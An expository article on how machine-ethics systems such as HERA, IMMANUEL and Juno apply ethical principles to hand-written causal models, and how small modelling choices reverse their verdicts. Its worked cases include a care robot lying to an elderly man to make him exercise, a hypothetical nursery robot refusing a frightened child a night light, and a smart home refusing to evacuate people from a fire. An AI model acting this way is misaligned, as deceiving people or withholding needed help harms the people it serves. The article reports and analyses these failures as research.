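# Hand-built causal models in machine ethics, and how robots might learn them from observation or dialogue

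## What a causal model is and why ethical rules need one

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that can judge or follow moral standards themselves. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its publications range from essays on what a machine ought to do to working prototypes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the practical work and found 49 papers describing 48 systems. The usual argument for building such machines is that machines are taking over decisions from drivers, doctors and credit assessors. Forbidding a machine to act does not avoid the moral question, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

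Roboticists use the term "moral competence" for the abilities a robot would need to know the norms of the place it works in, have words for them, judge actions by them, act accordingly and explain itself afterwards. Causal models are used mainly for judging actions. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, presented a software library that takes a description of a situation and a rule from moral philosophy, and computes whether the rule permits a given action. (HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents".) Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) similarly use separate models for actions, causes and ethics. Such systems can apply the same ethical rule to different cases, but each case needs its own description of the situation.

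### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with rules for how the value of each depends on others. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give a very small one, about a person who presses a light switch in order to read. It has four variables, each either true or false, and two equations:

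`lightOn := press and not bulbBroken`

`canReadBook := lightOn`

Each line is a structural equation, a rule that determines one variable's value from the variables that cause it. The effect is on the left and its causes are on the right, and unlike in ordinary algebra, the two sides cannot be swapped. Nothing in the model determines `press` or `bulbBroken`, so their values must come from outside it. If the person presses the switch and the bulb is intact, the light goes on and the person can read.

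The same model can be drawn with arrows from `press` and `bulbBroken` to `lightOn`, and from `lightOn` to `canReadBook`. No arrow runs straight from `press` to `canReadBook`, because pressing the switch helps only by turning on the light. If the modeller had left out `lightOn`, there would be one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables the model includes. The drawing also contains less information than the equations. Its arrows would be the same if the light needed only one of its two conditions instead of both. Neither the drawing nor the equations include the modeller's assumption that the house has electricity, and the equations are right only while it does.

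The equations are causal because they describe what happens when someone intervenes on a variable, which means setting it from outside, overriding its own equation and leaving the others unchanged. If somebody connects the lamp to a battery so that it shines whatever the switch does, `lightOn := true` replaces the first equation in the model. The person can now read, since the equation for reading still holds, but `press` keeps whatever value it had, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. A neighbour who sees the light on an ordinary evening can conclude that somebody pressed the switch, but the person who attached the battery can't conclude this from the light being on.

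Interventions give a test for causes. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. In a situation where someone pressed the switch and could read, setting `press` to false and working through the equations again leaves the light off and makes reading impossible, so pressing the switch was a but-for cause of being able to read. The intact bulb was also a but-for cause, since breaking it would have had the same result. The test therefore finds everything the outcome depended on in that situation, and does not pick out one event as *the* cause.

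The but-for definition is also known to miss some causes. Lindner and Bentzen mention an agent who shoots a person already about to die of poison. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot does not count as a but-for cause of the death. More elaborate definitions exist for such cases, but Lindner and Bentzen keep the simple one because it is enough for their own examples.

### Why adding up the outcomes is not enough

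Two well-known thought experiments show how an ethical rule can use this test. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push another person in front of it (in many versions, off a bridge), which kills that person and saves the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, many people find the diversion permissible and the push wrong.

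Counting deaths cannot explain the difference. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, score the switch case with utilities, numbers stating how good or bad each consequence is. The one person's death gets −1 and survival +1; for the five together the numbers are −5 and +5. Their equations, with the variables spelled out, are these:

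`oneDies := throw`

`fiveDie := not throw`

A footbridge model in the same style needs a change in the second line. What saves the five there is what happens to the person on the track:

`oneDies := push`

`fiveDie := not oneDies`

The scores are identical. The difference appears only if the action is carried out and an intervention then makes the one person survive.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
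| Total if the agent acts | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Total if the agent refrains | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| The agent acts, but the one person survives by intervention | The five live | The five die |

A harm is a means if the agent reaches the goal through it, and a side effect if the agent would reach the goal without it. In the switch case, the death on the side track is a side effect, because the five would still be safe if the one person jumped clear. Lindner and Bentzen run this check on their own model of the switch case. In the footbridge model, the death is a means. The principle of double effect lets an agent accept harm as an unintended side effect that a greater good outweighs, but never use harm as a means. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) includes a version with two people in danger instead of five, where the principle again permits the switch and forbids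 the push.

Utilitarianism, in the version that Kuhnert and colleagues use, requires the action with the highest total utility, whatever the agent causes or intends. Applying it still means working out what each option leads to, but a list of final outcomes is enough. Double effect requires more than that list because it also considers how the good outcome came about. Rothfus (2025), in *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, starts from the common criticism that consequentialists neglect this causal structure. In his framework, the rival theories can share a single decision rule and differ in its inputs.

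The footbridge model above makes things rather easy for the principle, though. It treats being hit by the trolley and dying as one event. A more careful modeller might separate them:

`hit := push`

`oneDies := hit`

`trolleyStops := hit`

`fiveDie := not trolleyStops`

If we intervene in the model so that the person survives, the body still stops the trolley and the five still live, so the death becomes a side effect and pushing somebody in front of a trolley looks acceptable. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so closely connected to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of those means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose. In the finer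 model, that means testing `hit` instead of `oneDies`, and `hit` is a but-for cause of the rescue. A modeller could also give `hit` its own negative value, which seems reasonable for a collision with a trolley, and the principle would again forbid the push. Either repair works, but a person has to think of it while writing the model.

### Things that go together without causing each other

The arrows have to be right as well, and observed patterns can suggest wrong ones. In 1999 researchers in Philadelphia reported, based on questionnaires, that children who had slept with a light on before the age of two were more often short-sighted later. The National Eye Institute's *Myopia Development and Nighttime Light Exposure in Infancy* (2000) describes two other groups that, working independently, found no such link the following year. One group had studied 1,220 children, and Science News' *Myopia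 link to night lights doubted* reports that between 17 and 22 percent were short-sighted, whether they had slept in darkness, with a night light or in full light.

Both groups also noticed that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave a light on. Since parents' short sight also helps to predict their children's, it may have produced the pattern in the earlier data. A common cause of this kind, which can make one variable look like a cause of another, is a confounder. In a drawing, one arrow would run from the parents' eyesight to the night light and another to the child's eyesight, with none between the light and the child. (The example concerns infants only. *Photobiomodulation Therapy*, a 2026 review, cites recent studies of school-age children in which more light at night did go with more short sight.)

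Both drawings fit the same observations, but they predict different results if somebody intervenes. If the confounder explains the pattern, removing every night light would not change the children's eyesight. A randomised trial can settle such a question because it is an intervention. A coin toss decides which nurseries get a light, so the parents' eyesight no longer affects the choice.

If a robot made this mistake, it would lead to a moral one. A nursery robot with a rule against causing harm and a model in which night lights damage children's sight would refuse to leave the light on for a frightened child. Its rule and logic would be sound, but its model would contain an arrow from night lights to eye damage that should not be there. Causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal structure from data, have the same problem whenever the confounder is missing from the data.

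### What somebody has to supply

HERA's own format, the causal agency model, is a causal model of one decision with actions, consequences, intentions and moral values added. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, describe its contents in plain terms. Counting the choice of variables separately, somebody has to supply five things for every situation:

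- The options. In the switch case these are throwing the switch and refraining. If the bystander could also shout a warning and the modeller forgets it, no ethical rule will consider it.
- The relevant variables. As the footbridge showed, the verdict can depend on whether "is hit" and "dies" are one variable or two.
- The causal links, meaning a structural equation for each consequence.
- The moral values. Kuhnert and colleagues remark that survival might deserve 0 instead of a positive number, since the people were alive to begin with, and that their own findings do not depend on it. Double effect as HERA implements it does depend on it. That version requires the agent to intend something of positive value, and with survival at 0 the bystander at the switch intends nothing of the kind.
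- The intentions. The bystander who throws the switch intends that the five do not die, and does not intend the death of the one.

Values and intentions are a problem because the modeller's own moral opinions can influence them. Lindner and Möllney show this with a rule that judges an action only by its intrinsic value. If pulling the lever has a value of 0, the rule permits it. According to many textbooks, this kind of ethics forbids pulling the lever, and a modeller who agrees can get that result by giving the pull a negative value. Lindner and Möllney conclude that a moral judgment depends on the model of the situation as well as on the principle.

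Intentions have a similar weakness. Research by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose one bystander diverts the trolley onto a worker to save five people, and another does it to spare a rare wildflower. Someone who says that only the second bystander meant to kill the worker is probably letting their moral verdict shape the description. A modeller who did the same would write the verdict into the intentions, and applying the principle of double effect would then reproduce that verdict.

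In the HERA software, all this goes into a short text file, which someone has to write first. A trolley problem takes only a few lines, but a robot in somebody's home will keep encountering situations for which nobody has written a file. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this at the end of their 2017 paper: "One limitation of the current work is the need to engineer causal agency models." They hoped that robots would eventually acquire the models themselves, "either from observation of actions or from dialogues with humans". They had already made a start on moral values, which their robot could revise after seeing people praise or punish something. They left uncertainty about causal links and intentions to future work.

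## The HERA robot: moral judgments from models written by hand

HERA's format goes back to earlier work by one of its three developers. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, saw the gap between robot engineering and informal ethics as the main problem of the field. Bentzen argued that formal logic could help close this gap because it forces people to decide what their concepts mean. The proposal placed a robot's possible actions at the start of a causal network and represented the robot's intentions as sets of consequences.

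In a talk the same year, Bentzen used this format to apply the principle of double effect to a rescue robot from an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues. According to *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, the robot protected other robots, which stood in for people, by moving in front of them as they approached a dangerous area. When two of them were equally far away, the rescue robot could dither and save neither. In the dilemma based on this experiment, blocking people causes them slight discomfort but makes them turn away from the danger.

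Lindner and colleagues then wrote software that could run such checks, and gave it several ethical principles instead of one. They argued that an action that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate or ask for advice when its principles conflict. But people may blame a robot more if it hesitates. In a 2018 pilot study that Lindner reports in *Felix Lindner Publications*, 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. Viewers who did not already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same action if it sounded uncertain.

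The robot that runs HERA is called IMMANUEL, short for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes". It stores its ethical principles as logical formulae, separately from its models of situations. A program called a model checker applies a principle to a model and reports the verdict, along with which of the principle's conditions the action meets or violates. IMMANUEL then picks matching movements and sentence patterns from a database, partly to give the impression that it is thinking. For instance, it can explain that the principle of double effect forbids a lie because lying would use a bad means. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people discuss such a case with it.

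This design lets people inspect both the principle and the model. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that a system that applies an explicit moral theory is generally easier to verify than one that learns ethical behaviour from data. The disadvantage is the one HERA's developers admitted. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) considers HERA much more flexible in its ethics than other attempts, but objects that people must create the causal models beforehand and that the robot cannot change them in a new environment. The second objection is a little too strong, because IMMANUEL could already revise its moral values, though not the causal arrows.

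### The parts of a model

One example in the 2017 paper involves a care robot in the home of the elderly Mr. Smith. The robot is supposed to get him to exercise and eat healthily, but he is very unmotivated, so it lies and tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The lie gets Mr. Smith to do his daily exercises.

Formally, a causal agency model has six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W). In the lying case they contain the following:

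| Part | What it is | In the lying case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actions | `lie`, `refrain` |
| C | The possible consequences | `falseBelief`, `motivated`, `exercises`, `healthy` |
| F | One structural equation for each consequence | The four equations below |
| I | What the agent intends by each action | By lying: `lie` and `healthy` |
| u | Utilities, as whole numbers | `falseBelief` −1, `healthy` +5, `not healthy` −5 |
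| W | The options | Lying or refraining |

The equations form a single chain:

`falseBelief := lie`

`motivated := falseBelief`

`exercises := motivated`

`healthy := exercises`

Every variable is either true or false, so the model cannot represent Mr. Smith as partly convinced or slightly healthier. Variables without a stated utility count as neutral. Each option in W makes exactly one action true, so in this simple version W adds little to the list of actions. In versions with background facts, such as the broken bulb in the light-switch example, each option also sets whether those facts are true.

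The format puts a few limits on intentions. An agent always intends the action itself, cannot intend both a thing and its opposite, and can intend only consequences that the action influences. Within those limits, the modeller chooses what the agent intends. Here the modeller specified that the robot intends Mr. Smith's health but did not include his false belief among its intentions.

In HERA, `healthy` depends on `exercises` if changing `exercises` changes `healthy` for at least one combination of values of the other variables. The equations must not form a loop, so no variable may depend on itself through a chain of such links. Better health might well make Mr. Smith keener to exercise too, but the modeller would have to leave out that effect or use separate variables for his motivation this week and next week.

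Because of this restriction, each option has exactly one outcome, and HERA can compute it level by level. It first computes the consequences that depend only on actions (level one), then those that also depend on level-one consequences (level two), and so on until every variable has a value. The lying case has four levels with one variable each. All four consequences are true if the robot lies and false if it refrains.

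### How an intervention spreads

HERA finds causes by intervening on the model, as in the light-switch example. If we let the robot lie but set `falseBelief` to false, `motivated` becomes false because its equation copies `falseBelief`, and `exercises` and `healthy` then become false too.

The change spreads like this because every variable outside the intervention still follows its own equation, as Lindner and Bentzen make clear in their 2018 paper. The less careful wording in the 2017 paper, taken literally, would leave all those variables at their old values. Mr. Smith would then stay motivated and healthy even after the intervention had removed his false belief, and no event would ever be a but-for cause of a later one. The 2017 paper's verdict on the lie makes sense only with the 2018 wording.

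The term "direct consequence" can also mislead, because HERA's papers use it for anything that has the action as a but-for cause, however many variables lie between the two. Mr. Smith's health is therefore a direct consequence of the lie, although it is at the far end of the causal chain.

### Three principles as checks

The utilitarian principle is the simplest. It permits an option if no other option has a higher total utility. HERA's totals include the utility of things not happening, such as a person not dying.

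The Pareto principle, which borrows an idea from economics, compares two options consequence by consequence instead of adding up their values. One option dominates another if it has all of the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The principle permits every option that no alternative dominates. A modeller using only this principle could therefore mark consequences with plus and minus signs instead of numbers.

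Double effect has five conditions, and an action must meet all of them:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than 0.

Condition 4 forbids using harm as a means, and is the only one of the five that depends on whether one consequence causes another. Condition 5 also uses causation, because it excludes anything that would have happened without the action.

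### The lie, and the same lie with one arrow changed

Lying to Mr. Smith has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining has a utility of −5 because of his poor health, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options because neither dominates the other. Lying causes a false belief that refraining would avoid, while refraining loses the good health that lying would bring.

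The lie meets four of the five conditions of double effect. The act of lying has no utility of its own in this model, so it counts as neutral. The robot intends only Mr. Smith's health, which is good, and the lie's good consequences outweigh the bad ones by 4. But the lie fails condition 4. Without the false belief, Mr. Smith would not be motivated, exercise or become healthy. The false belief is therefore a bad consequence that is a but-for cause of a good one, so the principle forbids the lie.

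Lindner and colleagues mention another way to write the model. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself could assign the −1 to the lie instead of the false belief. Double effect would still forbid the lie, but because of condition 1, so IMMANUEL would have to explain the verdict differently.

A different change to the model, which Lindner and colleagues do not discuss, reverses the verdict. It replaces the second equation and leaves everything else alone:

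`motivated := lie`

The arrow to `motivated` now starts at the lie instead of the false belief. We can repeat the test by letting the robot lie and setting `falseBelief` to false. Mr. Smith is still motivated, because his motivation follows directly from the lie, and he exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief is now a side effect. The other four conditions are unchanged, so double effect permits the lie.

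In both the original model and the altered one, lying makes all four consequences true and refraining makes all four false, so the utilitarian and Pareto verdicts do not change. A robot that lied to Mr. Smith on some days and refrained on others could not tell from whether he exercised which model was right.

The models differ only in what would happen if Mr. Smith heard the story and did not believe it. In the original, he would stay in his armchair, while in the altered version he would get up anyway, perhaps because he was touched that the robot had gone to so much trouble. The original seems much more plausible. But "the lie motivates him" is a natural description of the case, and a hurried modeller could turn it into the altered equation without noticing that this makes the lie permissible.

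One could object that anyone who tells a lie intends the other person to believe it. A modeller who agreed could add `falseBelief` to the robot's intentions. Condition 2 would then forbid the lie in both models, so an equation that reversed the arrow would no longer change the verdict. But this safeguard depends on the modeller having thought about what lying involves.

The difficulty in the footbridge case was deciding which variables to include. Here the two models have the same variables and differ only in one arrow, which is easier to resolve. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) treats structural equations as descriptions of objective features of the world, even though judgments about what caused what also depend on the modeller's choice of variables. On this view, one of the two equations for Mr. Smith's motivation is wrong, and an experiment could in principle show which.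 *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which presents a more elaborate definition of causes than the but-for test, concedes that much depends on choosing the "right" variables, but it offers only some rules of thumb for doing so and no general theory.

### The man who would die either way

In the boat case, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people on board. If the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, he will die but the other three will survive. If it does not, all four will drown. The equations are these:

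`boatSinks := not throw`

`bigManDies := throw or boatSinks`

`othersDie := boatSinks`

The big man's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1. The deaths of the other three have a combined utility of −3 and their survival +3. The crew intends that the three do not die.

Throwing the man overboard has a total of −1 + 3 = 2 and refraining has −1 − 3 = −4, so the utilitarian principle requires throwing him overboard. The Pareto principle gives the same verdict, unlike in the trolley case. The only bad consequence of throwing him overboard is his death, and he would also die if the crew did nothing, so throwing him makes nobody worse off than refraining would.

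Double effect also permits it, which is surprising because the principle is supposed to stop people from sacrificing one person for others. Lindner and colleagues explain this with the but-for test. If the crew had not thrown him overboard, the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned anyway. So throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and his death is not among the consequences summed in condition 5.

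The explanation depends on the weakness of the but-for test shown by the example of the poisoned shooting victim. If a man drowns after the crew throws him into the sea, most people would say that the crew killed him, whatever would have happened otherwise. But counting the death would not change the verdict in this model. The sum in condition 5 would be −1 + 3, which is still above 0. The death would not become a means under condition 4 either, because the equations don't connect it to the rescue. If the man survived in the water, the boat would still float and the other three would still live.

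The three are saved because the man is no longer in the boat, and the model assigns no utility to his absence. This is the problem of closeness again. A modeller who thought throwing a person into the sea was bad in itself could give `throw` a negative utility, and condition 1 would then forbid the act.

These are the verdicts for the lie, the boat and the trolley case in which a bystander can throw a switch:

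| | Trolley: throw switch | Trolley: refrain | Boat: throw man | Boat: refrain | Lying: lie | Lying: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

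Each principle produces a different row, which is why Lindner and colleagues chose these three. Utilitarianism always favours acting. Double effect forbids only the lie. The lie has the mildest harm of the three cases, but it is the only one where the modelled harm is a means.

Double effect gives no verdict on refraining because of how the models represent refraining. In the trolley case, the equation for the five deaths contains `not throw`, and the variable `refrain` does not appear in any equation. Refraining can therefore let harm happen but never cause it, as the developers intended. Their treatment is slightly inconsistent, since their table marks refraining as "not applicable" but their text calls it permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Philosophers have long argued about whether letting someone die is better than killing them, and in these models the modeller settles the question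 when writing the equation.

### Do people respond to the same structure?

If people's moral judgments depend on a dilemma's causal structure, as the principles do, people should react differently to the boat and the trolley. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) had already made a similar proposal in psychology. They use causal structure to partly explain why, when people judge two dilemmas in a row, the first judgment often affects the second, but sometimes only when the dilemmas come in one order.

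Kuhnert and colleagues used HERA's models to predict which dilemmas people would find hard. In the trolley case, the person who dies if the bystander acts would otherwise live. Utilitarianism requires action but the Pareto principle permits either option, so someone drawn to both principles has a conflict to resolve. In the boat case, the man who dies if the crew acts would also die if it did nothing, and both principles require action. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier.

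They added a pregnancy case. If doctors treat a pregnant woman, her triplets will live and she will die. If they do not, she will live and the triplets will die. The equations are the same as in the trolley case, except with three deaths instead of five, so people should find the two cases about equally hard.

Kuhnert and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three pairs of dilemmas. For each pair, they chose the harder decision, assuming the aim was to save lives, and rated how much harder it was on a slider from 0 to 100.

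| Pair | Choices for the harder decision |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy or trolley | 30 pregnancy, 30 trolley |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 pregnancy, 22 boat |
| Trolley or boat | 44 trolley, 16 boat |

The choices fit the predictions. The preference for the trolley over the boat is clear, and one that strong would be very unlikely if people were choosing at random. The result for pregnancy and the boat is weaker. Kuhnert and colleagues report it as statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but an exact two-sided test of 38 against 22 gives a p-value of about 5.2 percent, just above that threshold. The slider ratings gave no further support, because within each pair the average rating did not differ significantly between people who chose one dilemma and people who chose the other.

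The boat was also the only case of its kind in the experiment, so it may have seemed easier for some reason unrelated to the arrows, such as the wording of the story. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled another such case, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked aircraft before terrorists crash it into a populated area, but they did not include it. They asked for a replication with more participants and better balanced materials. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) is not that replication, because it reports the same 60-person experiment.

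Other research suggests that people's moral judgments depend on features of causal structure that don't affect HERA's verdicts. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis from Göttingen, found that people can judge an action more leniently when it leads to harm through a chain of events than when it causes the harm directly. A chain can make the connection seem weaker and the harm harder to foresee. In HERA, a consequence four steps from the action counts as much as an immediate one. A modeller can therefore add neutral intermediate variables to a simple chain without changing the verdict, though the same detail might change a person's judgment.

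### Who is affected, and how

The models so far do not represent people. A variable such as `fiveDie` has a utility, but the model does not record who dies. Lindner and colleagues listed this as a second limitation of their 2017 system, because some ethical principles depend on whether the person who suffers a harm also gets something in return.

Lindner and Bentzen needed that information for Kant's principle that one should never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their Kantian causal agency models keep the actions, consequences, equations and options, but replace the list of intentions with a list of goals for each action and drop the utilities. In addition to any background facts, the modeller must list everyone who matters morally in the situation, including the agent, and state which events affect each of them, and whether for better or worse.

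That makes the file longer. The earlier trolley model had two consequences, one for the single person and one for the group of five. The Kantian version lists six people, each with a survival variable, an equation for it, and entries stating that survival is good for that person and death is bad.

With this information, HERA can check Kant's principle. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrower one, an action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects the person and is also a but-for cause of one of the goals. The broader one requires only that the action or something it causes affects the person. Under either definition, the principle permits an action only if everyone it treats as a means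 is also treated as an end.

In the trolley case, the bystander does not use the single person as a means under the narrower definition, because the death is only a side effect. Under the broader definition the bystander does, and since none of the bystander's goals benefits that person, the principle forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller decide which definition suits the application.

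The Kantian principle can permit a harmful means, which double effect, applied strictly, does not. If Bob has his leg amputated to survive, the amputation harms him, but the principle permits it because his survival is the goal and benefits him.

Some of Kant's examples do not fit these models. Kant thought it wrong to waste one's talents, but a lazy person who could have been a great artist is not using anybody. Lindner and Bentzen could not find a way to represent what is wrong with this and left the case open. They also formalized only one version of Kant's principle. Another version tests whether a person could want the rule behind their action to become a universal law, and in 2018 they still considered formalizing this version an open problem. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) has since presented a logic for it.

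Their most striking example is harmless. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased:

`aliceHappy := giveFlowers`

`celiaHappy := aliceHappy`

Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, and making Alice happy with the flowers is a means to it. The Kantian principle therefore forbids the gift, even though it makes both women happy and harms nobody. If the modeller adds `aliceHappy` to the list of goals, the principle permits the gift. This changes only Bob's goals in the model, not his action or its results. Utilitarianism and double effect would permit the gift either way.

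The modeller could get the same result by accident. HERA checks only the people on the list, so if the modeller forgot to include Alice, the principle would permit the gift without any change to Bob's goals. Lindner and Bentzen accept this to some extent, because their models are meant to represent what the agent considers possible, and they do not think an agent uses people it does not know it is affecting. They also admit that the full list can get long. For example, anyone who takes a taxi would have to include the driver and count the driver's earnings among their own goals.

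Students now write these files too. The University of Edinburgh slides present the flowers case as a finished model, then ask the class to write models for two more examples from the 2018 paper. In one, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice without ever intending to pay her back.

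## The smart home that would not evacuate: how a hand-written model fails

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presented Juno, a re-implementation of HERA for agents that keep making decisions as their surroundings change. Two of HERA's three developers, Bentzen and Lindner, worked on it. The test case was a smart home that can turn on lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the house if there is a fire. Dennis and Fisher later described how a version of this home that used the principle of double effect would not evacuate people from a fire at night, because that would have meant turning on the lights.

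### Four equations and a light bulb

The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. With the names shortened, its equations are these:

`lightsOn := turnOnLights`

`canSee := lightsOn or daylight`

`leaveHouse := evacuate and canSee`

`safe := leaveHouse or not danger`

Safety has a utility of +10. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and everything else is neutral. Turning on the lights is intended to make them go on, and attempting an evacuation is intended to make people leave. In this case, there is a fire, the house is dangerous and it is dark outside.

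The system can take either action, both or neither. The last column of this table shows which of the five conditions of double effect each option fails:

| Option | Can people see? | Are they safe? | Total utility | Conditions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Lights only | Yes | No | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Evacuation only | No | No | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

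A utilitarian system would do both. Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to condition 4, which forbids using harm as a means. If the system does both and we then set `lightsOn` to false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights have a negative utility and are a but-for cause of the rescue, so they count as a harmful means. Raising the value of safety from 10 to a million would make no difference, because condition 4 does not weigh the harm against the good. Double effect therefore permits none of the four options, and Juno does nothing when it finds no permissible action.

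The table also shows two failures that Dennis and Fisher do not discuss, and because of them the model as printed would forbid the evacuation even in daylight. The combined option fails condition 2 because the system intends something with a negative utility. It also fails condition 3 because none of the system's intentions has a positive utility. Leaving the house is neutral in this model, and safety is not listed as an intention.

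Dennis blamed the intentions in an earlier account of the case, in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023). The intentions are the easier part to fix. Juno's developers had already noticed that users found it hard to specify the goals of each action, so for the Kantian principle they let users list goals for the whole system. Juno then treats a consequence as the goal of an action if it is on that list and the action causes it. With safety as the only goal, the same method would produce acceptable intentions for double effect. Condition 4 would still forbid the evacuation, because it does not depend on intentions.

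Each line of the model looks reasonable on its own, so the problem is easy to miss. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue against a claim that supporters of explicit models often make, that the people affected can read a model and sign it off, which would make the system correct by construction. They admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect, and think that many other people would have missed the problem too.

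### The repair and its price

The four authors of the Juno paper could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a consequence of the lights being on:

`electricityUsed := lightsOn`

The −1 moves to the new variable, `electricityUsed`, and `lightsOn` becomes neutral. If we set `electricityUsed` to false, the lights stay on and people still get out. The harm is now a side effect, and once safety is among the intentions, the evacuation meets all five conditions. The 2021 paper already attached its −1 to a variable for electricity instead of to the lights, although it does not give the equation for that variable.

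The repair implies that a lamp could shine without using electricity. An electrician might well make `lightsOn` depend on `electricityUsed` instead, and the system would again refuse to evacuate. The repair can be defended by saying that the harm lies in the electricity bill or the pollution, and that the family would be just as safe if the bill never came. That description is fair, but somebody found it after seeing the wrong verdict. Splitting "is hit" and "dies" into separate variables made pushing a person off the footbridge look acceptable in the same way. In both cases, the modeller's own moral opinion can decide the verdict.

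Nallur and colleagues mention that the use of electricity could instead be treated as unintended or as harmless. Only the second would satisfy condition 4, but it would give the home no reason to turn off the lights in an empty room.

Repairing the lights would not be enough in every version. The slides for the talk *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) also give leaving the house a utility of −1, presumably for the inconvenience. Since people become safe by leaving, leaving is a second harmful means, and the evacuation would be blocked by day as well.

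The fault lies in HERA's format rather than in the principle of double effect. The usual examples of double effect involve deaths and injuries, and few people would think that using a light bulb wrongs anybody. But HERA's format has only one kind of negative number, so it cannot distinguish a mere drawback from a wrong. Other formal approaches have similar trouble. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* notes that existing systems would either forbid surgery, because cutting a patient is a harm, or need people to write in an exception.

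### How else the model could be wrong

In the smart home, the modellers put a value on the wrong variable. The same few lines could go wrong in other ways.

The model may be missing a variable. Thick smoke can make it impossible to see even with the lights on, but the equation for `canSee` does not include smoke. The system would turn on the lights, attempt the evacuation and conclude that everyone had left.

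A causal link may be missing or wrong. The printed model has no equation for `danger`, although its rules require one for every consequence. If the software treated a variable without an equation as false, it would classify people in a burning house as safe, and a utilitarian system would leave them there to save electricity. Dennis's slides include the missing link from fire to danger, so it was probably lost when the model was simplified for print. Mr. Smith's case showed that redirecting one arrow can also reverse a verdict.

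A careless designer may enter the wrong value. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey by the computer scientist Vivek Nallur, discusses a robot whose designers ranked Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics by giving violations different negative utilities. Nallur warns that a typing error could reverse the robot's priorities while leaving the code valid. Other values are matters of opinion. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier version of the smart home, which could keep a child quiet with a video game while the mother wrapped Christmas presents. They counted the game as bad for the child, so the principle of double effect forbade it. The 2021 paper counts games in the evening as good for children. Both choices were deliberate, and parents disagree about this too.

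Finally, a situation may arise that nobody foresaw. In a gas leak, for example, switching on a light can cause an explosion, but in the model, lights only help people see.

Testers have a reasonable chance of finding a bad value or a reversed arrow, because either can produce an odd verdict in a familiar case. A missing smoke variable is harder to find this way, because every test case written in the model's own variables will also leave out smoke.

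### Switching between prepared models

Nallur objects that HERA cannot revise its causal graph in light of new information, contexts or environments. Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate, and argues that systems with rules fixed in advance will struggle with new situations.

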